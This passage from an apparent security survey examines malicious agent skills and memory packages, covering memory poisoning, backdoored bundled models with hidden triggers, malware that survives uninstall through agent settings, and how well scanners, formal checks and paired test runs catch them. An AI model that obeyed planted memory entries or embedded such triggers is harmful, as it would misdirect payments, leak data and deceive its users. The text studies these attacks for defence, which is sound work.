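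All four numbers can also change. Attackers can raise m for a particular user by making a package more attractive, as Saha and colleagues did with one sentence and AIR did with an advert. They can raise r by putting the instruction in a part of the skill that the agent always reads. The company can lower d by limiting its agent's permissions. If the collector can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to upload them will fail.

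The chance that a user has installed the required packages matters even more for combined attacks. If a user picked two packages independently and at random, the chance that both were malicious would be 0.003 × 0.003, or 9 in a million, and the two would still have to come from the same attacker and work together. An agent suite removes this protection because a user who approves it installs all its skills at once.

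## Laboratory tests of memory, context and bundled models

The skills in those experiments caused harm during the task in which the agent read them. In memory poisoning, the agent saves a false or harmful statement, which causes harm in a later task without further action by the attacker.

### The life of a memory entry

A memory entry goes through four stages: the agent writes it, the memory module stores it, a later request retrieves it, and the model uses it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these stages with a supplier's invoice. On 30 May a user asks an agent to review a PDF about a new supplier. An attacker has added a payment instruction, described as valid until 30 June. The agent saves the account details as a supplier preference but leaves out the date. On 13 July it processes an invoice, retrieves the preference and pays the obsolete account.

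By July, the agent's note on how the supplier wanted to be paid also no longer showed whether it came from the user or from a document that a stranger had edited.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, explain where the origin disappears. They describe memory as a store S with two functions:

W: C → S  and  R: Q → P(E)

W turns the agent's current context C into an update to the store, and R turns a later query from Q into a set of stored entries. The context reaches W as a single text that mixes the user's messages with web pages and tool results, and models can't reliably distinguish these sources. Most systems also have no check between deciding to save something and saving it. R later returns entries without verifying their origin, and the model treats them as prior knowledge.

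### Routes from outside text to memory

Dash and colleagues identify four ways content can enter an agent's memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, or follow a standing rule in its system prompt to save whatever seems useful. Compaction may write a summary of the conversation into memory. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable skill.

To compare these routes, the researchers wrote 3,240 test cases in which a document, email, web page or tool result contained something an outsider wanted the agent to remember. They inspected the memory afterwards, then opened a new session and asked a related question to see whether the entry affected the response. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. The "later effect" columns count only cases in which the agent had stored the entry.

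| Route and content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction, immediate | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Explicit instruction, dependent on the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Standing rule, false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Standing rule, false record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
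| Finished task turned into a skill | Not supported | Not supported | 58.3% | 61.7% |

About 5% of attempts worked from start to finish against OpenClaw and 43% against Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two figures for each route and averaging the results. Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from the software around it. Hermes saves information more readily and adds its saved memory to the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. These features help Hermes with long projects but also make it easier to poison.

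In the compaction result, summaries preserved an outsider's claims, which is a second danger besides the loss of the user's own rules in *Governance Decay*. This happened because compaction prompts usually include an instruction to keep what is important but none to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

The rates could be quite different with another model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the text in a block labelled as untrusted, so those tests don't show what happens when an agent fetches the material itself.

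### False records of past success

Many agents keep records of tasks that went well and imitate them when a similar task comes up. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested what happens when some of those records are false. They gave a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o a document with code that built a memory store of 110 records. A hundred described sound methods, and the other ten presented unsafe shortcuts as proven practice, such as marking a skipped data check as passed.

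The researchers then sent the agent 12 ordinary requests about work such as cleaning data and writing reports. For each request, the agent searched its memory by wording and by meaning, took up to three records from each search and combined them. It retrieved 48 records in total, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned. Poisoned records made up 9% of the store, so the agent retrieved them about five times as often as it would have by choosing records at random.

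That ratio probably overstates the danger. Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the requests, and several requests covered the same subjects as the poisoned records, such as anonymising data. They also write that the agent adopted the shortcuts, but they counted only what it retrieved, not what it then did.

The set-up is closer to a malicious package than to a single bad document, because an outsider supplied the whole store, including the valid records, and the agent only ran the code that installed it.

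### From a stored entry to a later action

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) measured whether false information stored in memory changed an assistant's later actions. They adapted five published memory systems to work as an office assistant, ran each with four models and let it process a simulated week of emails and calendar events. The attacker then sent an email or an invitation. In one example, the email claimed that a colleague's address had changed. When the user later asked the assistant to write to that colleague, the message went to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, the assistants stored the false information about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

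The 98% figure is not very surprising, because most of these systems save nearly everything they receive. Only two, Mem0 and ExpeL, fell below 100%, and both rewrite incoming text before saving it. ExpeL also had the lowest rates of later harm, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because ExpeL presents its memories to the model as past examples rather than as facts.

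Other memory systems extract facts from a conversation, reword them and discard the rest. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems, each holding 2,000 harmless entries and one poisoned entry meant to be triggered by a particular phrase. This process defeated most older attacks. One worked 72% of the time on a personal assistant with plain storage but only 2% of the time with Mem0. The researchers' own attack, designed to survive rewording, succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests. The agents answered other questions about as accurately as before, so their owners would have had little reason to suspect anything. After 40 more rounds of harmless conversation, the attack still worked at least 90% of the time.

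The attacker needs the phrase to appear in a later request to trigger the entry, for instance through a document that the user asks the agent to read. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make the agent retrieve a poisoned entry for any question on a chosen topic. This was much harder, and the agent retrieved the entry for at most 35.4% of the questions.

For someone choosing a memory package, the most useful result in *MemPoison* comes from a test on Hermes, where the model itself decides what to save. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with several models, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which saved the false entry in only 20% of attempts. When a separate memory system did the saving, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the poisoned entry in 88% of tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was better at keeping harmful text out of memory than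 at resisting it afterwards. The two tests differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. If the conclusion is right, installing a package that takes over the saving could remove a protection the model had provided. Replacing the summariser had a similar effect in *Governance Decay*.

### Swapping one honest module for another

Chen and colleagues measured how far attacks got, on average, when only the memory module changed. They ran 310 cases on 24 set-ups, which combined OpenClaw and Hermes with three models and four memory modules: the agent's own memory, Mem0, a version of Mem0 that links related entries, and A-MEM, which stores structured notes.

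| Stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote to memory | 91.1% |
| The harmful content was in the stored entry | 84.2% |
| A later task retrieved it | 76.1% |
| The agent adopted it | 53.7% |
| The intended harm followed | 50.3% |

The largest drop came after retrieval, when the agent had the entry in its context but did not adopt it. The form of storage did not by itself protect the agent. In one smart-home case, all four modules kept and later retrieved a planted rule to share details of locks, cameras and the network with an after-sales group.

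Changing the module raised the rate of complete attacks in some set-ups and lowered it in others. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, replacing the agent's own memory with the linked version of Mem0 cut complete attacks from 57% to 41%. On Hermes with MiniMax-M3, plain Mem0 raised them from 35% to 49%. A company therefore can't choose a safe module from a ranking and would have to test each candidate in its own agent. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per set-up, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

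### Checks on writing and retrieval

Tools that detect prompt injection catch only some of these attacks. A false claim that a colleague has a new address, for example, contains no order for them to find. PromptArmor, the best of the four tools that Dash and colleagues tried, caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless material. It caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit instructions or similar warning signs, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with the same method, which caught 85% of payloads phrased as orders and 6% of those phrased as polite statements.

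Filtering out unnatural-looking text worked somewhat better against the attack in *MemPoison*. The strictest setting cut the attack's success rate to 40%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions to 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting.

Torres and colleagues propose checking each entry before the agent saves it and again when a request retrieves it. In the strictest version, one model scores an entry on points such as its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model looks for signs that the attacker has misled the first. With three of the four models tested, the check before saving reduced the share of attacks stored to 15% on average, but the small Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%. With both checks, the attacks' average success rate fell below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama, and the agents' answers became only slightly worse.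 The attackers in this test did not know about the defence, so an attacker who did might get more through.

### When the memory package itself is malicious

In nearly all of these experiments, bad content enters an uncompromised memory module. Torres and colleagues explicitly assume that the memory is "fully resilient to out-of-band tampering". The attacker in *MemSecBench* cannot modify the module either. A malicious memory package would control the store, so it would not need to trick the agent into saving anything.

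Two studies come closer to that situation. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add memory entries directly, for example through a compromised plugin, but cannot read earlier entries or watch the agent. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tasks in which a skill appends a section to the agent's memory file without the agent's involvement. The file is plain text, and nothing checks it for tampering. In both studies the attacker adds to the memory but does not compromise the module that retrieves the entries.

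The effects of a fully malicious module must therefore be inferred from its interface. A package that stores entries and answers queries could change a true entry, hide it or invent a new one. It could also work correctly except on certain requests, such as those involving payments.

A rough estimate is possible from the stages that Chen and colleagues measured. For an outside attacker, the chance of success is

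P = w × r × u

where w is the chance that the entry gets into memory, r is the chance that a later task then retrieves it, and u is the chance that harm follows once it has. In *MemSecBench* the product was about 0.50. A malicious module could always supply its entry, which makes w and r equal to 1 and leaves u, or 0.503 / 0.761 = 0.66. The true figure could be higher or lower, since an agent might react differently to entries that never got past the earlier stages in the experiment.

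A module can bypass a user's rule by hiding the entry that contains it, without persuading the model to break the rule. If the user has told the agent to confirm any change of bank details by telephone, and the module never returns that rule, the model may accept a change without the call because it never received the instruction. A malicious context engine could also leave rules out of the current conversation, with effects like those that *Governance Decay* measured for unintended omissions.

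The defences also look weaker against a malicious module. A retrieval check outside the module could still inspect the entries the module returned, but not those it withheld. If the check relied on source labels stored with each entry, the module could falsify those labels.

Srivastava and He suggest that the agent should sign each record of a successful task:

σ = Sign(H(q ‖ R), K)

Here q is the request, R is the record of how the agent handled it, H is a function that reduces the two to a short fingerprint, and K is a secret key. The agent would ignore any retrieved record without a valid signature σ. The researchers did not test the idea. If the harness kept the key out of the module's reach, the module could no longer alter or invent signed records, but it could still hide a record or return a genuine one that was out of date. An agent could also sign a false statement it had taken in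 good faith from an email.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no defence against attacks that come through third-party components and unfold over several sessions. The search largely left out industry reports, so companies may have defences that are not in the survey. Chu was also the only person who classified the papers.

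### Trained models inside packages

Some skills include a small trained model that makes decisions within the skill. The agent's main model stays the same, so a user who checks which model the agent runs would see no change.

Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BadSkill*, built skills that contain a bundled model and hidden behaviour. Each skill converts the user's request into a set of named settings, which the bundled model scores. If the score is below a threshold, the skill does its advertised job; otherwise, it runs a hidden routine. The researchers trained the model to give a high score only when several settings had particular values at once, each of which looked ordinary by itself.

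The researchers tested eight open models, with between 494 million and 7.1 billion parameters, on eight skills with a trigger and five without. Across 396 requests that matched a trigger, the hidden routine ran 97.5% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model. It never ran with clean models. The researchers also sent 571 requests that should not have triggered the routine, including near misses, and the largest reported drop in accuracy on these was 4.2 percentage points.

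A reviewer who read every file in such a skill would find instructions, code and hundreds of millions of numbers. The trigger appears nowhere in the text because it exists only in how the numbers combine. Running the skill may not reveal it either. Suppose the trigger requires specific values for three settings, and each setting has its required value in one request out of 20, independently of the others. Only one request in 8,000 would match, so a reviewer who tried 1,000 random requests would have about a 12% chance of seeing the hidden routine at least once.

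A reviewer can't tell from the model's weights (the numbers set during training) when the hidden routine runs, but may still be able to see what it does. In *BadSkill* the routine was a separate branch of the skill that wrote a harmless marker file. A careful reviewer might notice that a model was choosing between two routines and ask what the second was for. A bundled model that writes summaries or selects memories could leave no such clue, because its weights would determine both the harmful output and when it appears. Tie and colleagues did not test that case or adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model and would be just as hard for a reviewer to read.

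*SkillTrojan* (2026), by contrast, hid encrypted fragments in the skills' scripts and did not alter the models. Simple screening by a language model did not reliably catch these skills, but an inspector can at least examine the code and treat unexplained encrypted text as suspicious.

*BadSkill* shows that a small model can learn a hidden trigger reliably, but not how often a skill containing such a model would get past a marketplace's checks. The researchers worked in a simplified imitation of OpenClaw and tested no defences. A signature on the model file would not reveal a hidden trigger, because a publisher can also sign a model that contains one.

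### What stays behind after removal

Uninstalling a package deletes its own files. It may not delete what the package wrote elsewhere, or what the agent later produced from it.

In *SkillJack* (2026), the researchers let an agent turn poisoned records of past tasks into skills, then deleted the records. On 25 test tasks, the skills led to policy violations in ten before the deletion and eight after it. The reported persistence rate of 80% rests on only those ten cases. The deletion did not change the skills, so the small drop may be due to chance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites this result to argue that repairing an agent requires tracing everything derived from the bad source, wherever it is stored.

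Attackers already use agents' settings to help malware survive removal. In May 2026, an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 npm packages. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the malware added one start-up command to Claude Code's settings and another to those of a code editor. These commands ran the password-stealing program again when a session began or the user opened the project folder. Clearing the agent's conversation history or replacing its model would not have removed either command. Nor would these steps remove lines that a skill has added to instruction files such as AGENTS.md. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the agent cannot tell such lines from those its user wrote.

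A clean-up can fail even when nobody resists it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident with no attacker, in which an oversight agent removed an unwanted package and added a rule against similar changes. Eighteen hours after the incident, 107 of the package's skill folders were still on the computer, and a damaged index no longer listed 17 of the original skills. Nobody had noticed either problem, but by the third day a full review had found and repaired both.

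Chen and colleagues measured how well agents repair their own memory. The agent removed or neutralised the harmful entry in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but it kept all the useful entries in only 62.5%. It did both in 56.1%. Replacing the agent's own memory with the A-MEM module raised the rate of clean repairs from 46% to 88% on OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered it from 51% to 24% on Hermes with GPT-5.5.

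### What a clean rollback would need

*OBLIVION* (2026) treats removing a skill as a search for everything that could bring it back, including helper files, memory entries, registry records and transcripts. Earlier research found that uninstalled Android apps also left behind data that later apps could use to steal passwords.

In the invoice example, the false preference might have been included in a summary of the supplier's terms, which the agent might then have used to write a skill for paying invoices. Deleting the preference would not remove the summary or the skill. To find them, the harness would need a record of the sources of each entry, summary and skill, and of which package handled each one. The harness would also have to keep this record out of the package's reach, or a malicious memory module could omit its own changes.

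Deleting everything on the resulting list would also destroy accurate information. If a summary draws on nine accurate messages and one false entry, the agent should rewrite it from the nine accurate messages. The full conversations that OpenClaw keeps on disk would help, provided no plugin had altered them. Search indexes need rebuilding too, since *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that leftover indexes, summaries and copies can bring the false content back after an apparent clean-up.

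A simpler method is to copy the agent's memory, settings, skills and instruction files before installing a package, and to restore the copy if something goes wrong. This undoes the package's changes to those files, but it also erases whatever the agent has legitimately learned since. A company might accept that loss if it found the problem after two days, but probably not after six months.

Either way, the company would want to check the repair. The same survey describes After-DeleteBench, a test that compares systems that saw a piece of information and then deleted it with systems that never saw it. A company could adapt the idea by giving the same tasks to the repaired agent and to one that never had the package. Consistent differences between them would suggest that some effect of the package remained. The company would also have to review the log of what the agent had done in the meantime,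 because restoring its files does not recall an email or reverse a payment.

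## Tests of scanners and formal checks

Repairing an agent after installing a bad package is slow and uncertain, so a company would much rather catch the package first. The company can inspect a package in four main ways.

### Four ways to check a package

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill presented as a tool for diagnosing connection faults. Its instructions have the agent bundle diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a server, so no single file reveals the theft.

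A pattern-matching scanner compares files with a list of warning signs, such as particular commands or the fingerprints of known malware. It is fast and gives the same result every time. It might flag both the credentials and the upload in this skill, but many legitimate skills read credentials and contact servers, and the scanner can't detect whether the two are connected. It also misses anything that isn't on its list, including most harmful instructions in ordinary English.

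Data-flow tracing follows information from where a skill reads it to where the skill sends it, so it could show that credentials end up in an upload. It works best on code, because English doesn't state operations in a fixed form. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, therefore use a language model to translate each instruction into simple program code, which they connect to the skill's scripts. The five models they tested correctly translated 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 test instructions.

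A language model can also check whether a skill's instructions and scripts, read together, fit its advertised purpose. It might flag a tool for connection faults that needs cloud credentials, for example. Reassuring descriptions or text aimed at the model can mislead it. Results also depend on which model is used. With AI-Infra-Guard, a free scanner from Tencent, Zhao and colleagues caught 94% of malicious skills using GPT-5.4 but only 61.5% using GPT-OSS-120B.

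Finally, a tester can run the skill in isolation with fake credentials, as Liu and colleagues did. This would catch the upload and any code that the skill fetches while running. It can't catch dormant triggers like those in their study, and it can miss malware that hides its harmful behavior when it detects a test environment. An instruction that only changes the agent's advice leaves no trace in files or connections, so somebody still has to judge the advice.

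Wang and colleagues built MalSkills, a scanner that combines the first three methods. When they removed the language model's final judgement, false alarms on 100 harmless skills rose from 5 to 49. When they instead removed the rule-based search for sensitive operations, the share of malicious skills caught fell from 92% to 27%. Even so, a package disguised carefully enough can evade any check that only reads its files.

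### Scanners compared on the same skills

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and a language model wrote the other 3,214. The researchers kept a generated skill only if its harm showed up when an agent ran it in isolation. A text-only attack qualified if a second model judged that the agent had either obeyed the instruction or recognised and refused it. The harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

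| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Patterns and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | Patterns and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, without a model | Patterns | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Patterns | 28.7% | 2.1% |
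| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The three scanners in the table that use a language model caught most of the malicious skills but also flagged many harmless ones. On a marketplace where few packages are malicious, nearly all of their alarms would be false. VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate is partly an artifact of the test, because ClawHub already screens skills with VirusTotal and the harmless skills in the test had all passed that screening.

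Most scanners did worst on attacks written as instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with only malicious text. Cisco's scanner, run with a model, caught 96.5% and 83.1%. Both caught only about a third of the skills that had the agent put biased or false content into its answers. These are hard to recognise because legitimate skills also specify the agent's role and what its answers should contain.

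In Guo and colleagues' tests, Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of the text-only attacks and more than 91% of every type of harmful behaviour. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that even the strongest scanner collapses on such attacks. However, Sentry also flagged almost one in four harmless skills. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, while AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner used GPT-5.4-mini, so some of its lead may come from the model. The 97.6% probably overstates Sentry's detection rate, because the test would have excluded text attacks too subtle for the judging model to notice.

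The ranking changed when the researchers counted only the 703 real malicious skills. VirusTotal rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard fell to 74%. Most of the real skills delivered ClawHavoc-style malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. A company that chose its scanner by performance on past attacks could get one that detects little besides ClawHavoc-style malware.

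Only 12 of the 703 skills attacked the agent's goals or instructions. One contained a script that rewrote the agent's prompt to give it a new purpose that included collecting other agents' system prompts. Twelve is too few to measure how well any scanner finds such skills, so almost all the evidence on this kind of attack comes from generated examples.

### Harm that looks like ordinary work

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does not use a language model. It scores a skill on five measures: dangerous keywords, unusual data patterns, flows from sensitive files to the network, odd combinations of software libraries, and mismatches between what the skill declares and what its code does. Data flow has the most weight. The scanner flags any skill that scores at least 25 out of 100.

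The researchers tested the scanner on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones covering 16 types of attack. They made most of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into real skills. The scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills. In the main run, 63.4% of the skills it flagged were malicious, which implies that it also flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. In a second analysis, averaged over five subsets, the figure was 89.4%, which implies a false-alarm rate closer to 1%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

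| Type of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sending the user's data to an outside server | 26 of 28 |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 |
| Fetching and running an outside script | 8 of 29 |
| Altering the computer's settings | 2 of 9 |
| Deleting or damaging the user's files | 0 of 11 |

A command that deletes a project folder looks the same in an attack as in a clean-up tool, and the difference is whether the user wanted the folder deleted. The scanner caught the five prompt injections only because they also contained blocks of code. Some of these groups are very small, and catching none of 11 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 24%.

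Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 run some of the code-based attacks in isolation. Claude recognised 84% of the skills that ran a supplied program, and the scanner 42%. The scanner did better on skills that hid code inside other data, catching 93% to Claude's 56%. Using both would probably catch more than either alone.

### Scanners tested by their developers

In its developers' own test, MalSkills caught 92 of 100 malicious skills from ClawHub and wrongly flagged five of 100 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, the closest of five rivals, caught 96% of the malicious skills on which it gave a clear verdict but wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. MalSkills tended to miss skills whose harm lay in their documentation, such as guidance that led users to an outside download. Most of the harmless skills it flagged had detailed instructions for installation or scheduled tasks.

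Zhao and colleagues' October 2026 study is a stronger comparison because it tested eight tools on the same 234 skills, half of them malicious, and ran each tool that uses a language model with five different models. These results are averages over the five models, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published accuracy figures. SCS is the researchers' own tool, and SkillSpector comes from NVIDIA.

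| Tool | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SCS | 95.2% | 24% |
| MalSkills | 93.7% | 60% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 89.7% | 53% |
| SkillSpector | 88.2% | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.3% | 18% |

MalSkills' false-alarm rate was 12 times as high in the new test as in its developers' test. None of the five models in the new test was the one the developers had used, and the harmless skills were also different, so the new result doesn't prove the old one wrong. But it shows that a false-alarm rate measured on one set of skills is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

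False-alarm rates were much lower when the developers scanned whole catalogues. MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 public skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would have flagged about 7,500 harmless skills. SCS flagged 2,473 of 66,157 ClawHub skills, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious. It therefore wrongly flagged at most about 3% of harmless skills. A likely reason for the lower rates is that the tests used popular skills, which tend to do more and so contain more for a scanner to flag.

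The share of malicious skills a scanner catches also depends heavily on the test. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, ran Cisco's scanner without a language model on three collections, and it caught 71%, 26% and 7% of the malicious skills. The 7% was for the real attacks that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. Ou and colleagues' own tool, designed for small models that a company can run on its own computers, had the best overall score on all three collections but missed 26% of those real attacks.

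MalSkills, SCS and the tool by Ou and colleagues each came first in a test that its own developers ran. Guo and colleagues didn't test a scanner of their own, so their ranking deserves more trust.

### A proof about permissions

A skill can be unsafe even if a scanner finds nothing. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) tries to prove the narrower claim that a skill never uses more access than it declares. A tool called SkillFortify performs this check.

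Bhardwaj starts from the Dolev–Yao model, a way of analysing security protocols that assumes the attacker controls the whole network. In Bhardwaj's version, the attacker can intercept, insert, alter or block packages on their way to the user, publish skills with false declarations, and change marketplace entries. The attacker can't forge a signature without the key or break out of a correctly built isolated environment. Bhardwaj proves that no attacker describable in these terms can do more, so a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones.

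SkillFortify divides access into eight resources, including files, the network and the command line. Each has four levels, in the order none < read < write < admin. For every resource r, the tool estimates the level I(r) that the skill needs and compares it with the declared level D(r). The estimates are deliberately high. A web address in the text, for example, counts as at least read access to the network. If A(r) is the highest level the skill uses in any run, the proof has two steps:

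1. A(r) ≤ I(r), because the estimate is never too low.
2. I(r) ≤ D(r), because the skill passed the comparison.

It follows that A(r) ≤ D(r) for every resource, so the skill stays within its declared permissions.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that the first step holds only for operations the tool can find in the skill's files. The proof doesn't cover commands that a skill assembles while running. The check also needs a declaration to compare against, and OpenClaw doesn't require one. SkillFortify works only before installation. Bhardwaj specifies how a system could enforce the same limits while a skill runs, but hasn't built such a system.

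On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless generated skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the malicious ones (92.6%) and flagged none of the harmless ones. It caught 21 of 24 prompt injections, but only 4 of 8 skills with names that imitated a known skill and none of the 8 that reused the name of a company's private package. It would need a list of legitimate names to find those.

These results don't test the proof. Bhardwaj reports that pattern matching alone would have caught all 250 skills and that the data-flow rule caught no others. The harmless skills were also easy to classify because a program had generated them to contain nothing suspicious. In Zhao and colleagues' test, SkillFortify caught 91.5% of the malicious skills but also flagged 80 of the 117 harmless ones (68%).

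### A calendar skill that passes the check

Suppose a skill for planning the user's week declares that it will read the calendar and send mail. It needs both permissions to do its job, but one line of its text instructs the agent to mail the calendar to a stranger every Monday.

SkillFortify's eight resources don't include calendars or mail, but the same check would work if somebody added them. The skill needs read access to the calendar and write access to mail, and it has declared both. It would therefore pass the check, and the theorem would hold for it, but it would still send the calendar to the stranger on Monday.

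The check fails to protect the user because it limits each resource separately, while the harm comes from connecting two of them. A stricter rule could cover the connection. It would let the agent send data d to address a only if

a ∈ P(d)

where P(d) is the set of people the user has approved to receive that kind of data. This would block the Monday message as long as the software could recognise calendar data. But the agent could write "she is away until Thursday" without copying a single entry. To be safe, the software could treat everything the agent writes after reading the calendar as calendar data, but it would then have to ask the user to approve a great many ordinary messages.

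A language model reading the skill might well flag the unexplained address. It would be less likely to flag it if the address seemed to belong to a scheduling service, because the skill's text doesn't show who owns an address.

Even the stricter rule has no effect when no data leaves the computer. Suppose the line is instead an instruction to put one supplier's meeting requests ahead of everyone else's. The agent then fills the user's week with that supplier's meetings without sending the calendar to anyone.

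A context engine that leaves out a user's rule is even harder to catch this way. It can omit the rule without using files, the network or the command line, so it could pass the check with no permissions. Bhardwaj excludes attacks that manipulate the model's reasoning and says they call for tests of the agent's behavior at runtime.

### Comparing an agent before and after installation

In such a test, a company would start two copies of its agent from the same state, install the package in one, and give both the same tasks. It would record what each copy decided, including which tools it used, whom it wrote to, what it recommended and which rules it broke. To test the calendar skill, the company could fill a calendar with invented appointments and look for them in outgoing mail. The first run to reach the harmful line would probably expose it.

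*SkillSentry* (2026) runs the agent four times on each task, with and without the skill in both an ordinary environment and one containing a decoy chosen for that skill. It ignores any effect that also occurs without the skill and keeps the rest, such as an action aimed at a different target. Comparing the two environments shows whether the decoy prompted extra behaviour. If a run never reaches the behaviour under test, SkillSentry marks the test as unresolved, so that a skill cannot pass just because the agent never opened it.

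Other researchers have used paired runs mainly to find out whether skills work. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) compares runs that differ only in the installed skill to trace failed tasks to that skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) uses paired runs to show which decisions a skill changes. For example, agents reliably used the old name of a command-line tool until a skill got them to use the new one.

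People install skills to change what an agent does, so a change in behaviour isn't a warning sign by itself. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) found statistically significant shifts in reasoning or actions in six of seven agent set-ups after the researchers added auditing skills. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which changes would be unacceptable.

Averages can hide those changes. *The Regression Tax* (2026) separates the tasks that skills fix from the tasks they break, because the change in the pass rate is only

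(tasks fixed − tasks broken) / all tasks

A set of skills that fixes 12 tasks out of 100 and breaks 2 gets the same score as one that fixes 30 and breaks 20, since both gain 10 tasks overall. The score in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) has a similar problem because it averages security with accuracy and two other measures. A large gain in accuracy could therefore hide a loss of security. However, that method keeps a fixed set of other skills installed in both conditions, which is closer to how people use agents.

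These studies all test skills. To test a context engine, a company could adapt Chen's test in *Governance Decay* and count how often its agent breaks a rule after compaction, first with the default engine and then with the new one. The results are reliable only if the package's author doesn't know the tasks in advance and software outside the package keeps the record, because a malicious engine could be written to work properly when it detects a test or to falsify its own log.

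The number of runs limits what such a test can find. If a package does harm in a share q of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a package causes harm in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the harm depends on a hidden trigger that matches one request in 8,000, the tester needs about 24,000 runs. Testing is harder if the agent sometimes makes the same mistake without the package. The tester then needs about 600 runs with the package and 600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 5% at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

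The company would have to repeat the test after every update. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) automates this for agents that revise their own skills. It keeps the tests from earlier versions of a skill and uses them to decide whether the agent may use a changed version. Such tests measure a skill against its earlier versions, so a skill that was harmful from the start could keep passing.

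## Signatures, version locks and component lists

A test result applies only to the version the company tested, so the company also has to know that its agents are running that version. It can check this with provenance records, though each record covers only part of a package's path from developer to agent.

In an invented example, a small firm called Fernhill writes a memory plugin, Recall, and publishes it on ClawHub as @fernhill/recall. A company installs it so that its agent will remember how suppliers want to be paid. To trust what it runs, the company needs evidence about the publisher, the source code, the build, the finished package, the installation and anything the plugin downloads later.

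### Fingerprints and signatures

Most of this evidence relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same fingerprint.

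A fingerprint can show that two files are identical, but not who made them. For that, the author signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An installer that uses both accepts the downloaded code c only if

H(c) = h and Verify(K, h, σ) = true

where H is the hash function, h is the published fingerprint, K is the author's public key and σ is the signature. If the check passes, somebody who held the private key signed exactly this code. That person may still have stolen the key, and K may belong to an impostor.

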